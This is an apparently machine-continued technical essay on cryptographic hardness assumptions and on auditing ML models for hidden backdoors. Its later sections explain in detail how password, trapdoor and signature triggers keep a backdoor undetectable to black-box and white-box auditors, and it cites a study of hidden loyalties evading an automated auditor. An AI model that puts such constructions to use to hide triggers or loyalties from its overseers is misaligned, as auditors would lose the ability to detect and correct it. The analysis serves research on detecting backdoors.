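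Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, expects a proof much sooner. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. It had dropped from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any algorithm for 3SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. The result that VP ≠ VNP then raised it by a point. By the next day, OpenAI had also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. He had never expected a lower bound for matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

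Both men believe that P ≠ NP but disagree about when it will be proved. Fortnow's argument is more specific because he can name what the new techniques fail to handle. But his earlier forecasts were too cautious, and he admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI models finding proofs themselves within five years. He still thinks P versus NP needs techniques that AI will not come up with on its own.

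### The natural-proofs barrier

Cryptography itself gives one reason why a proof is so hard to find. The usual plan for proving P ≠ NP is to show that some NP problem has no small circuits, meaning circuits with polynomially many gates. This would be enough, because every efficient algorithm has equivalent small circuits, one for each input length. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that nearly all the known proofs of this type, which covered only restricted kinds of circuit, had the same form. Each relied on a property of truth tables (complete lists of a function's outputs) that met three conditions:

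1. a computer can check the property in time polynomial in the size of the table;
2. a fair share of all truth tables have it;
3. no function with small circuits has it.

Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural and showed that a natural proof against general circuits would also break pseudorandom functions. A truly random function often has the property the proof relies on, but a pseudorandom function with a fixed key lacks it because it has small circuits. An attacker could therefore distinguish the two by reading the whole truth table and checking for the property.

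A truth table for *n* input bits has 2ⁿ entries, which is too many for an efficient attacker to read. The argument therefore needs strong pseudorandom functions, whose security grows quickly with the length of the key. If breaking a *k*-bit key takes 2 to the power √*k* steps, for example, a function with 20 input bits and a key of 20⁴ = 160,000 bits should withstand about 2⁴⁰⁰ steps of attack. Its truth table has only about a million entries, so the attack would need only about 2⁶⁰ steps even if checking the property took the cube of that number. The function still has small circuits, because the key length, *n*⁴, is polynomial in *n*.

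If strong pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that an NP problem lacks small circuits. A natural proof also cannot show that one-way functions resist attackers with small circuits, since this would imply the same lower bound. People who believe in strong cryptography should expect natural proofs to fail, so the lack of a proof so far is only weak evidence against the assumption.

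Other methods may still work, including diagonalization, the oldest technique in the field. It builds a single function that disagrees with every small circuit in turn, so it need not use a property that many functions share. Aaronson notes that both proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with a diagonalization, which should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier.

### Failed attacks and unrelated candidates

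Without a proof, belief in one-way functions rests partly on a long record of failed attacks. Mathematicians studied factoring well before cryptographers needed it to be hard, and since the late 1970s a fast method would have been extremely valuable. But this record is mostly evidence about the methods people have tried, and some hardness assumptions have failed after years of scrutiny. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption scheme that had reached a late round of the US competition for quantum-resistant standards, with an attack that took about an hour on one processor core. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stood for about 25 years before an AI model refuted it.

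The variety of candidates is a better reason for confidence. Factoring, lattices, error-correcting codes and scrambling functions with no obvious algebraic structure all seem to give one-way functions. We need only one of them to work, and we don't need to know which. If *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ are the candidates, the function that applies each of them to a separate input is one-way as long as at least one candidate is, because an attacker has to invert them all. Leonid Levin went further and described a single function that is one-way if any function is.

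However, the candidates could fail together. A large quantum computer would break both factoring and the elliptic-curve systems that now protect much internet traffic. An efficient algorithm for an NP-complete problem would break every candidate. If we accept Aaronson's figure of 96% for P ≠ NP, our confidence in one-way functions cannot exceed 96%, however many candidates we collect. It should be somewhat lower, to allow for Heuristica and Pessiland, the scenarios in which P ≠ NP but one-way functions do not exist.

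### Learning with errors

Lattice problems come with an additional argument. The most useful of them for cryptography is learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Someone picks a secret list *s* of *n* whole numbers modulo *q*. Each sample consists of a random list *a* of the same length and the number

*b* = *a*₁*s*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*s*ₙ + *e* (mod *q*),

where *e* is a small random error. The search version of the problem is to find *s* from many samples. The decision version is to distinguish such samples from pairs in which *b* is completely random.

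Without the errors, LWE would be school algebra. Take *q* = 17 and the secret (3, 8). The list (5, 2) gives 15 + 16 = 31, which leaves 14 modulo 17, and an error of +1 makes it 15. The list (1, 7) gives 59, which leaves 8, and an error of −1 makes it 7. Someone who ignores the errors has two equations:

5*s*₁ + 2*s*₂ = 15 and *s*₁ + 7*s*₂ = 7 (mod 17).

Multiplying the second equation by 5 and subtracting the first gives *s*₂ = 14, but the true value is 8. This turns two errors of size 1 into one error of size 6. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors quickly grow large enough to hide the answer.

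Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random instances of LWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain approximation problems on every lattice, such as estimating the length of its shortest vector to within a polynomial factor. Later work removed the quantum step for some versions. One simple part of the argument is that no secret is harder to find than a random one. Anyone who holds samples for *s* can pick a random list *t* and add *a*₁*t*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*t*ₙ to each *b*, which produces samples for the random secret *s* + *t*. Solving for *s* + *t* and subtracting *t* then gives *s*.

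A cryptographer who relies on factoring has to worry that the chosen distribution of numbers contains too many easy ones. Regev's theorem largely removes that worry for LWE. But it doesn't show that lattice problems are hard even in the worst case. P ≠ NP wouldn't show this either, because the NP-hardness results for lattices cover much finer approximations than the ones Regev's theorem needs.

The theorem also gives less assurance about systems in use. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) notes that the designers of Kyber, the scheme behind the US encryption standard ML-KEM, describe their reduction as "non-tight". A non-tight reduction loses a lot in running time or success probability, so a practical attack on the scheme might give only an impractical attack on the underlying problem. Confidence in particular key sizes depends mostly on the record of failed attacks.

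### One problem behind every one-way function

In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass found a natural problem whose hardness is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions. It concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a given string *x* of *n* bits within *t*(*n*) steps, where *t* is a fixed polynomial. This length is the string's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*ᵗ(*x*). A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

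Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when *K*ᵗ is mildly hard on average. "Mildly hard" means that for some polynomial *p*, every efficient algorithm gets *K*ᵗ wrong on at least a 1/*p*(*n*) fraction of *n*-bit strings.

The one-way function built from this problem takes a length and a program of that length, runs the program for *t*(*n*) steps, and outputs the length and whatever the program prints. Anyone who could invert this function could find *K*ᵗ(*x*) by asking for a program of length 1 that prints *x*, then length 2, and so on until the inverter succeeds. Because the inverter may fail on a small share of inputs, the construction first gives a weakly one-way function, which Yao's method then strengthens.

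The other direction uses the fact that a one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator. Each of the generator's outputs has a short program, consisting of the generator's code and the seed, whereas a truly random string almost never has one. An algorithm that computed *K*ᵗ on nearly all strings could therefore distinguish the two. The full proof needs a specially designed generator, because the algorithm might fail on exactly the rare strings that an ordinary generator outputs.

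The equivalence gives researchers a single problem to study, but it is not new evidence that one-way functions exist, since *K*ᵗ might turn out to be easy to compute. The hardness it requires lies entirely in correcting a small error, because *n* is already a close estimate of *K*ᵗ(*x*) for almost every string *x* of length *n*.

### What AI-assisted attacks changed in 2026

An attack can weaken a hardness assumption by reducing the work needed to solve the problem at the sizes people use, or by reducing the rate at which that work grows with size. The second is an asymptotic weakening, and it may have no practical effect.

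The September factoring record was a practical advance. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, used Claude to help factor an 896-bit number from the RSA challenge in about ten days with thousands of powerful chips. The record in 2020 was 829 bits. By the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the best published method, factoring a 2,048-bit number like those that protect websites takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. The record is a reason to stop using short keys, but it is not evidence that factoring has become easy.

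In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a better attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, and another on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds than the real one. According to The Hacker News (2026), the HAWK attack reduced the estimated number of operations needed to break one key size from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion. The attack still takes exponential time, and 2¹⁰⁸ operations is still far from feasible.

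By contrast, OpenAI's algorithm refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis has no practical use, but every theorem that assumed the hypothesis now has a false premise. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out when the algorithm starts to beat trying every possibility. Even the better of its two versions is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input large enough to benefit.

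The most important result for cryptography came on 30 November, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. In ordinary LWE, each sample needs a fresh list of *n* random numbers, so 256 samples with *n* = 256 need 65,536 numbers. The structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, generate the whole table from one list of 256 numbers by shifting it and changing some signs. Even with this saving, *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that ML-KEM needs 2,272 bytes to agree a key, where an elliptic-curve system needs 64. The rank *k* of a module lattice is the number of structured components, and the degree *n* is the size of each.

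Cryptographers knew that the extra structure might help an attacker, but the best attacks made no use of it. Anthropic's algorithm uses it, and for any fixed rank its running time is *n* raised to a power proportional to log *n*, which is more than any polynomial but far less than an exponential. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of cryptographers, several of whom saw the results two weeks before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and of the signature standard ML-DSA. Older attacks, which are already impractical, would take much less computation.

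An algorithm can be much faster than an older one in theory but much slower at the sizes used in practice. As a made-up example, suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2 to the power 20(log₂ *n*)². At *n* = 256 the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one 2¹²⁸⁰. At *n* = 65,536 the old one takes 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ and the new one only 2⁵¹²⁰. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the standards fix the degree *n* at 256, 512 or 1,024. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach higher security by raising the rank while *n* stays at 256, and the running time of the actual new algorithm rises steeply with rank. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces remarks in which Aaronson says that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve this.

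The same release contained good news about unstructured lattices, which include those in ordinary LWE. Martin's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that three companion papers support the security of lattice-based systems. Anthropic also found no better quantum attack on unstructured systems, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems of either type. CIRG treat this as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure against quantum computers. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's long-term confidence fell for structured lattices and rose for unstructured ones.

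These failures are stronger evidence than most because they come from a strong new attacker and were reported. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan said that attempts by the best AI models to break cryptography are the only thing that would make people trust it more. Failed attempts can build that trust only if the companies publish them. CIRG asked the companies to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put in.

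The US standards agency, NIST (2026), reached a similar verdict on the published attack. It said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to move to them faster. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* adds that the agency will retire older systems sooner than planned. It also reports that, the day before NIST's statement, other US agencies had acknowledged that recent AI discoveries affect systems now in use, though they saw no immediate or widespread threat. According to Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the warnings were prompted by unpublished findings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers. Public papers therefore omit some of the evidence about these assumptions, and the missing evidence is probably unfavourable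 to the older systems.

### Which audit theorems the lattice attack touches

The lattice-based white-box construction of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues relies on continuous LWE, a variant of LWE that uses real numbers instead of integers. Continuous LWE is hard if unstructured lattice problems are hard, so the new algorithm does not affect it. Their other white-box construction uses sparse PCA, a statistical problem that does not involve lattices.

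The attack matters for a theorem that assumes Ring-LWE or Module-LWE is hard for quantum computers over power-of-two cyclotomic rings, the family the standards use, with the rank fixed and the degree growing. The new algorithm takes more than polynomial time, so it does not yet refute the assumption that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm exists, but it does refute the stronger assumption that attackers need close to exponential time. CIRG expect improvements to the attack soon, and a polynomial-time version would refute the weaker assumption too.

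An author who wants to avoid the risk can often replace the structured problem with ordinary LWE, but this makes the model larger. An author whose trigger rule checks a digital signature has even more options, because any one-way function is enough to build signatures.

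## Auditing by queries alone: what counting proves and what cryptography adds

Some limits on black-box audits follow from counting queries, without any cryptographic assumption. Suppose a fraction ε of the bank's test applications are triggers, and the bank tests *m* applications drawn at random. Each test misses with probability 1 − ε, so they all miss with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. If one application in a thousand is a trigger, 1,000 tests miss every trigger 37% of the time. The bank needs 2,995 tests for a 95% chance of hitting at least one, and 4,603 for a 99% chance. Srivastava's figures, 2,996 and 4,606, are slightly higher because they come from a simpler formula, ln(1/η)/ε, where η is the acceptable chance of missing every trigger.

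If a bank runs *m* tests and finds no triggers, it can conclude with 95% confidence that triggers make up no more than about 3/*m* of applications, because at any higher rate, *m* tests would all come back clean less than 5% of the time.

Even very large tests can miss rare behaviours. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million real conversations to forecast how often new GPT-5-series models would misbehave. If a tester ran that many independent conversations and saw no hidden behaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate would be about 2.3 triggers per million conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations could still have about 230 triggers.

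These figures are for a model that misbehaves on every trigger. If it does so only a tenth of the time, the bank needs about ten times as many tests.

### What a clean record is worth

Developers usually fix each failure they find and keep testing, rather than stopping after a fixed number of tests, so they want to know how likely the next session is to show a new kind of failure. The classic estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. But a developer who checks this estimate after every session and stops the first time it is low will tend to stop when it is too low by chance.

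*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks the results. It treats testing as a bet that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level, say 10%. In a simple version, the developer starts with 1 unit, multiplies it by 1.1 after each session without a new failure, and multiplies it by 0.1 after each session with one. If the chance is 10%, the bet is fair, and a fair bet has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20. A developer who reaches 20 units can therefore stop, with 95% confidence that the chance has fallen below 10%.

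Being free to look at the results during the test adds only three sessions. Reaching 20 units takes 32 clean sessions in a row, while a test of fixed length would need 29. Testing real systems takes much longer because new kinds of failure keep turning up. On a set of coding-agent sessions with 538 categories of failure, Li and colleagues needed an average of 3,045 sessions to get below 10%.

A clean record is harder to interpret when an AI agent can make many attempts at a task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks with several milestones, which evaluators test separately by starting the agent just before each one. Suppose the agent fails ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start, evaluators can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task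 within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, that bound holds for only 10 attempts.

Both methods rely on an assumption about deployment that the tests cannot check. Li and colleagues allow deployment to differ from testing, but the tester must know how much more common each input will be in deployment, and this ratio must stay below a fixed limit. A secret trigger breaks both requirements. With a 40-bit checksum, triggers make up about one in a trillion of the bank's test applications but could make up all the applications from the company's customers. The ratio for those applications is then about a trillion, and the bank doesn't know which applications they are.

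Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment never exceeds its chance in the audit, whatever has happened before. They show why an average success rate is not enough. Suppose an agent passes every milestone in the 1% of runs where some hidden condition holds, and fails every milestone in the rest. It passes any two milestones together in one run out of 100, but an evaluator who tests them separately finds a 1% success rate at each and might expect it to pass both in only one run out of 10,000.

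### When triggers are more common in deployment

Srivastava calculates how badly this kind of difference can mislead a passive auditor, who draws test inputs at random. Let δ be the fraction of deployment inputs that are triggers and *L* the extra loss a trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof compares an honest model with an altered one.

Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test applications but a fifth of applications in deployment, and each one leads the altered model to a wrong approval, which counts as a loss of 1. If the bank runs 1,000 tests, there is about a 90% chance that none includes a trigger. The two models then give identical answers, so the bank must report the same estimate of risk for both, although the true risk is 0 for the honest model and 20% for the altered one. Whatever estimate it reports, its errors on the two models add up to at least 20 percentage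 points, an average of at least 10. Because this happens in about 90% of cases, the average error over all cases is at least 9 points.

In general, this argument gives an average error of at least (δ*L*/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ. Srivastava proves a bound half as large, (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ, because the proof uses only whether the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint. When *m*ε is at most 1/6, the weaker bound is at least 5δ*L*/24. In either version, more tests help little until *m* approaches 1/ε, and a larger δ increases the error without making the triggers easier to find.

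An auditor who can also read the model's internal activations might estimate the trigger rate without seeing any bad behaviour. Srivastava considers a probe, a detector that guesses from the activations whether an input satisfies the trigger rule. Suppose the probe catches 80% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of other inputs. If it flags 24% of real applications, the bank can subtract 10% and divide by 0.7 (0.8 − 0.1) to get a trigger rate of 20%. About 1,500 real applications are enough to estimate this rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. However, the bank needs applications from deployment and must know that the probe catches 80% of triggers, which is hard to measure without any known triggers.

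The same theorem also shows that the auditor can estimate the losses themselves, using a number of samples proportional to 1/(γ²ε²), where γ is the 0.7 in the example and ε is now the error the auditor will accept. That part of the proof contains a mistake. If every application caused a loss of exactly 1, the formula for correcting the probe's errors would put the average loss on triggers at 8/7 instead of 1.

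### Choosing the queries

An adaptive auditor, who picks each query after seeing the earlier answers, can sometimes find rare behaviours with far fewer queries than random testing. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses stages of rising severity to estimate how often behaviours such as extremely long or repetitive answers occur. Each stage sets a severity threshold that about a tenth of the prompts from the previous stage exceed, and continues from those prompts. Six stages reach behaviours that occur about once in a million prompts. With a thousand prompts per stage, that would take 6,000 queries, whereas random testing would need about three million for a 95% chance of seeing one example.

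*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives rare harmful answers to a single prompt. It uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a distribution where harmful ones are more common, then gives each a lower weight to correct for this. This takes fewer samples than repeating the prompt until a harmful answer appears. But the estimates vary between prompts with the same meaning, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about the model as a whole.

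Searching in stages works because a prompt that produces a fairly long answer is a clue to one that produces an extremely long answer. A combination lock gives a similar clue if it clicks whenever one switch is set correctly. A thief could open such a lock with 40 two-way switches in about 40 tries, but might need a trillion if it didn't click.

Srivastava's adaptive theorem uses triggers chosen at random, with each input having probability ε of being one. A random polynomial makes these choices independent for any *m* inputs. An auditor who has found no trigger so far has learned nothing about where to look next, so *m* queries find one with probability at most *m*ε. The auditor's estimate of deployment risk is then off by at least (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε).

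This bound is much weaker than the passive one because it has the small ε in place of δ. With ε = 0.001, *L* = 1 and 100 queries, it guarantees an error of only about 0.02 percentage points. An auditor who made no queries and always reported the honest model's risk would be off by only 0.1 points, averaged over the random choice of triggers. In the abstract on the paper's listing page, Srivastava gives a much larger bound, δ*L*/16, which the theorem does not prove.

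The theorem also omits the same abstract's condition that deployment must be spread over many inputs. If every application in deployment were the same, the auditor could query it and learn the risk exactly.

### A random password

A much simpler argument gives the strong result for adaptive auditors. Suppose the altered model behaves exactly like the honest one unless the input contains a password, which the company picked at random from the 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. Until a query contains the password, the auditor gets the same answers, and so makes the same queries, as it would with the honest model. The queries it would send the honest model contain at most *m* guesses, and the password is equally likely to be any string, so the auditor finds it with probability at most *m*/2ⁿ.

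The argument holds for any amount of computing power and any query strategy, because a wrong guess reveals only that that guess was wrong. With a 128-bit password, an auditor who made a billion billion queries would have about three chances in 10²¹ of finding it. The checksum in the loan example is a password of this kind, so it resists adaptive queries as well as random ones.

In deployment, the company can give its customers the password, and they may include it in every application they send. The trigger rate is then 2⁻ⁿ for a tester who guesses at random and 1 for the customers. The two-model argument from the loan example applies with δ = 1. An adaptive auditor's average error is at least (*L*/2)(1 − *m*/2ⁿ), or almost half of the largest possible gap, and the proof does not rely on cryptography.

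The bound weakens if the auditor can guess something about the trigger. Someone who learned half of a 40-bit password would have about a million possibilities left instead of a trillion. But partial knowledge may help less in practice than this suggests. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested audits on language models with a hidden loyalty to a particular party. A set of fixed black-box techniques and Petri, an automated auditing tool, both failed to detect the loyalty until the auditors knew whom it served, and even then detection rose only modestly. People who read Petri's conversations with the models found that the loyal behaviour had never appeared, so the tool's automated judge could not have flagged it.

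### A trapdoor that does no work

Srivastava goes on to offer a cryptographic theorem with the same conclusion as the password argument, namely that triggers are almost impossible to find in testing and present every time in deployment. It has four premises:

1. There is a family of trapdoor functions *f*ₛ, one for each index *s*. Inverting *f*ₛ is hard without the trapdoor, even for someone who knows *s*.
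2. The model contains *s*. Its input has two halves, *x* and π, and the input is a trigger when *f*ₛ(π) = *x*.
3. The people who use the model in deployment hold the trapdoor. Given a random *x*, they can compute a matching π and submit the pair.
4. The auditor is efficient and has only black-box access. The auditor knows neither *s* nor the trapdoor, and cannot get anyone else to compute *f*ₛ.

The proof lists three ways an auditor could find a match. They could start from *x* and invert the function, which is hard by assumption. They could start from π and compute *x*, which requires knowing *s*. Or they could guess a pair at random, which matches with probability only 2⁻ⁿ.

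The list is incomplete, because some trapdoor functions have matches that anyone can find without knowing *s*. One example is squaring modulo a secret *N*. For any *N* greater than 4, the square of 2 leaves remainder 4, so an auditor who submits *x* = 4 and π = 2 gets a trigger on the first query.

We could repair the proof by adding a random *n*-bit mask to the function's output and making it part of the secret. Each query would then match with probability 2⁻ⁿ, no matter how much computing power the auditor has. But the mask is just a password, and the repaired proof would work equally well with a function that is easy to invert.

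If the auditor learns *s*, the scheme fails completely, because they can choose any π, compute *x* = *f*ₛ(π) and submit the pair. Srivastava acknowledges this and makes the auditor's ignorance of *s* an explicit condition. The difficulty of inverting the function therefore doesn't protect the backdoor, whether or not the auditor knows *s*. An auditor who knows it can compute the function forwards, while any other auditor in effect has to guess a password. Kerckhoffs's rule allows only the key to be secret, so a cryptographer would want the scheme to survive an auditor who knows *s*.

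The people in deployment hardly need the trapdoor either, because they can also pick π first and compute *x* from *s*. This avoids a problem in the paper's version, which assumes that every *x* has a matching π. Under squaring modulo 77, for example, only 15 of the 60 numbers that share no factor with 77 have a square root. A trapdoor helps only when someone has to turn a particular *x* into a trigger without changing it, and a password can do that too if it has its own field.

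Srivastava also concludes that a large gap between the trigger rates in testing and deployment must come from limits on computing. This rests on a calculation showing that if the triggers are random, any fixed distribution of inputs contains them at the same average rate ε. The calculation is correct, but it fixes the deployment inputs before anyone draws the secret. The company's customers choose their applications afterwards, when they have the password, just as the people in deployment choose their inputs after learning a secret in the trapdoor theorem. If we allow this for a password, the trigger rate is 2⁻ⁿ in testing and 1 in deployment even when the auditor has unlimited computing power, because the customers know the password and the auditor does not.

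### What signatures add

The trapdoor scheme has the same weakness as the broken signature scheme based on squaring, in which a forger picks the signature first and computes the message from it. The modern definition of a secure signature counts such a message and signature as a forgery, so it excludes schemes with this weakness.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use signatures of this kind to prove that, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that no efficient black-box auditor can detect and that nobody can copy by studying its triggers. The trigger rule checks a digital signature, although Srivastava describes the backdoor as based on pseudorandom functions. The altered model gives whatever answer the company wants on inputs with a valid signature and behaves exactly like the honest model on all others.

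The central step is a reduction from forging signatures to finding a trigger. Suppose an efficient auditor, given the complete altered model, has probability *p* of finding an input on which it differs from the honest one. A forger could use this auditor as follows:

1. The forger receives a public key from the challenger in the signature game, but not the private key.
2. The forger runs the agreed training procedure and combines the resulting honest model with a check that uses the public key. The result has exactly the same distribution as the company's altered models, because the private key is not part of the model.
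3. The forger gives this model to the auditor, who returns an input on which the two models differ.
4. The models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so the forger reads the message and signature from this input and submits them.

The forger never asked for any signatures, so any valid pair counts as a forgery. They win with probability *p*, in the time it takes to train the model and run the auditor, so *p* is negligible if the signatures are secure. The reduction loses nothing in success probability, unlike the non-tight reductions for some lattice-based encryption. It also holds if the bank can compare against the honest model, since the forger has that model and can give it to the auditor.

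An auditor who only submits queries gets the same answers from both models until a query contains a valid signature, so their advantage in telling the models apart is at most the probability of submitting one. If an auditor had a 3% advantage after a million queries, a forger could run the same audit, check each query against the public key, and have at least a 3% chance of finding a forgery.

If the auditor can only query the model, a password hides a backdoor as well as a signature scheme does, and it needs no cryptographic assumption. Signatures make a difference when the auditor can also inspect the model. A white-box auditor can read a password stored openly in the model and use it. With signatures, the same auditor finds only the public key, which is enough to check a trigger but not to write one. The auditor may be able to read and run the whole trigger rule, but still cannot produce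 an input that satisfies it. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* therefore goes slightly too far when it says that opening the box may reveal the backdoor but would never allow anyone to reverse-engineer its mechanism. Hiding the rule from a white-box auditor takes different constructions and stronger assumptions.

The input also needs room for a signature. Common signatures are hundreds of bits long, and the company has to hide those bits in an application. A photograph has plenty of room, but a loan form with five fields may not, even if it could hide a 40-bit password.

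### Why old triggers do not help to make new ones

Passwords have another weakness, which matters most to the company. Anyone who learns the password from one cleaned application can use it on every other application. The company could hide the password from a white-box auditor by storing only the output of a one-way function applied to it, but the first customer could still resell the password. A signature, by contrast, is specific to the contents of one application, so copying it onto a neighbour's application has no effect.

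Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this property non-replicability and define it by comparing two observers who both have the altered model. Only one of the observers can also request triggers for applications of their choice. Each observer tries to produce two similar applications that the model treats differently, and the one who received triggers may not submit any of them as the altered application. The backdoor is non-replicable if the requests improve the chance of success by at most a negligible amount.

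The definition has to be a comparison because many models have ordinary adversarial examples, small changes to an input that flip the output even without a backdoor. Signatures don't stop people from finding these. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not analyse whether someone without the key could find adversarial examples as strong as the backdoor's. If they could, the company's key would be worth little to its customers, but the bank would be no safer.

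The proof first deals with an observer whose new application contains a valid signature. A forger could run this observer, get the requested signatures from the challenger, and submit the new signature. This step requires a slightly stronger definition of security than usual, because a new signature on a message the challenger has already signed must also count as a forgery. Otherwise the observer might slightly alter an old signature to get a new trigger.

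So, except with negligible probability, the observer's success comes from an ordinary weakness in the model. The observer who cannot request triggers can find the same kind of weakness by generating a new key pair, putting the new public key into the model, and running the other observer's method on the result. Because they hold the new private key, they can answer every trigger request themselves. Any weakness they find this way doesn't involve signatures, so except with negligible probability it is also in the original model.

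If the bank catches one of the company's customers, the application may therefore reveal that there is a backdoor. But it doesn't help the bank make another trigger, and neither does collecting more such applications. The white-box backdoors in the same paper lack this protection, since one trigger is enough to work out how to make the rest.

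## Auditing with full access to the weights

A white-box auditor who finds a signature check in the loan model cannot produce a valid signature, but knows that triggers exist because whoever holds the private key can sign any message. Cryptography can also hide whether triggers exist, so an auditor who has every line of a program may still be unable to tell whether any input would make it misbehave.

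### Whether a trigger exists, and which input it is

Suppose a program behaves normally unless its 128-bit input *x* satisfies *G*(*x*) = *y*. Here *G* is a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256, and *y* is a 256-bit string that the developer wrote into the program. The auditor can read both *G* and *y*.

If the developer picked *y* at random, almost certainly no input triggers the unusual behaviour. *G* has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so the probability that some input satisfies the test is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If the developer instead picked a seed and computed *y* from it, that seed is a trigger.

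An efficient auditor who could tell these cases apart would break *G*. An attacker in the generator game could write the challenger's string into the program, give the program to the auditor and repeat the auditor's answer. The attacker's advantage against *G* would then equal the auditor's advantage in detecting live triggers.

If the program instead used a one-way function that shuffles the 128-bit strings, each possible *y* would have exactly one matching input. The auditor would then know that a trigger exists, but not which input it is, because the function is hard to invert. This is a much better position for the auditor, who could reject the program for what it is able to do, whereas with *G* the test might be a harmless leftover.

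A developer who knows a seed can prove that a trigger exists by showing it, but one who picked *y* at random has no obvious way to prove that none exists. An honest developer would do better to take *y* from a source that nobody could have rigged, such as the digits of π.

### What honest models look like

An obvious objection to this example is that a loan model has no reason to compare anything with a 256-bit string, so the bank can refuse any model that contains such a test without knowing whether the test can succeed. The argument shows that a program with a live trigger looks like a program with a dead one, but honest training would produce neither.

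For this reason, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues define undetectability relative to a particular training procedure. An altered model that is undetectable relative to one procedure could be easy to detect relative to another.

Their signature backdoor does not meet this definition for ordinary training, since an auditor may recognise the signature check. They tried to make it less conspicuous by fitting a lattice-based check into a four-layer network of threshold and sine units, which looks more like something training might produce. However, they could not prove it undetectable. Backdoors for language models have had the same problem. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier construction that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. No efficient auditor can find a trigger, even with the weights, but the construction does not fully hide the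 backdoor's presence.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, a company can train a model by any procedure and then add a backdoor hidden from white-box auditors. The result requires honest developers to obfuscate their models before release too, so that honest models are just as unreadable as backdoored ones.

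Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues instead looked for an honest procedure that already leaves a large table of random numbers in the finished model.

### Random Fourier features

The procedure they chose, random Fourier features, comes from a 2007 paper by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht. It produces a network with one hidden layer. If an application consists of *d* numbers, each hidden unit has a weight vector *g* of *d* numbers, drawn independently from the standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and a random phase *b* between 0 and 1. On an application *x*, the unit outputs

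cos(2π(⟨*g*, *x*⟩ + *b*)),

where ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training never touches *g* or *b*. It only sets how much each unit counts in a final weighted sum, and the model approves the application if that sum is positive.

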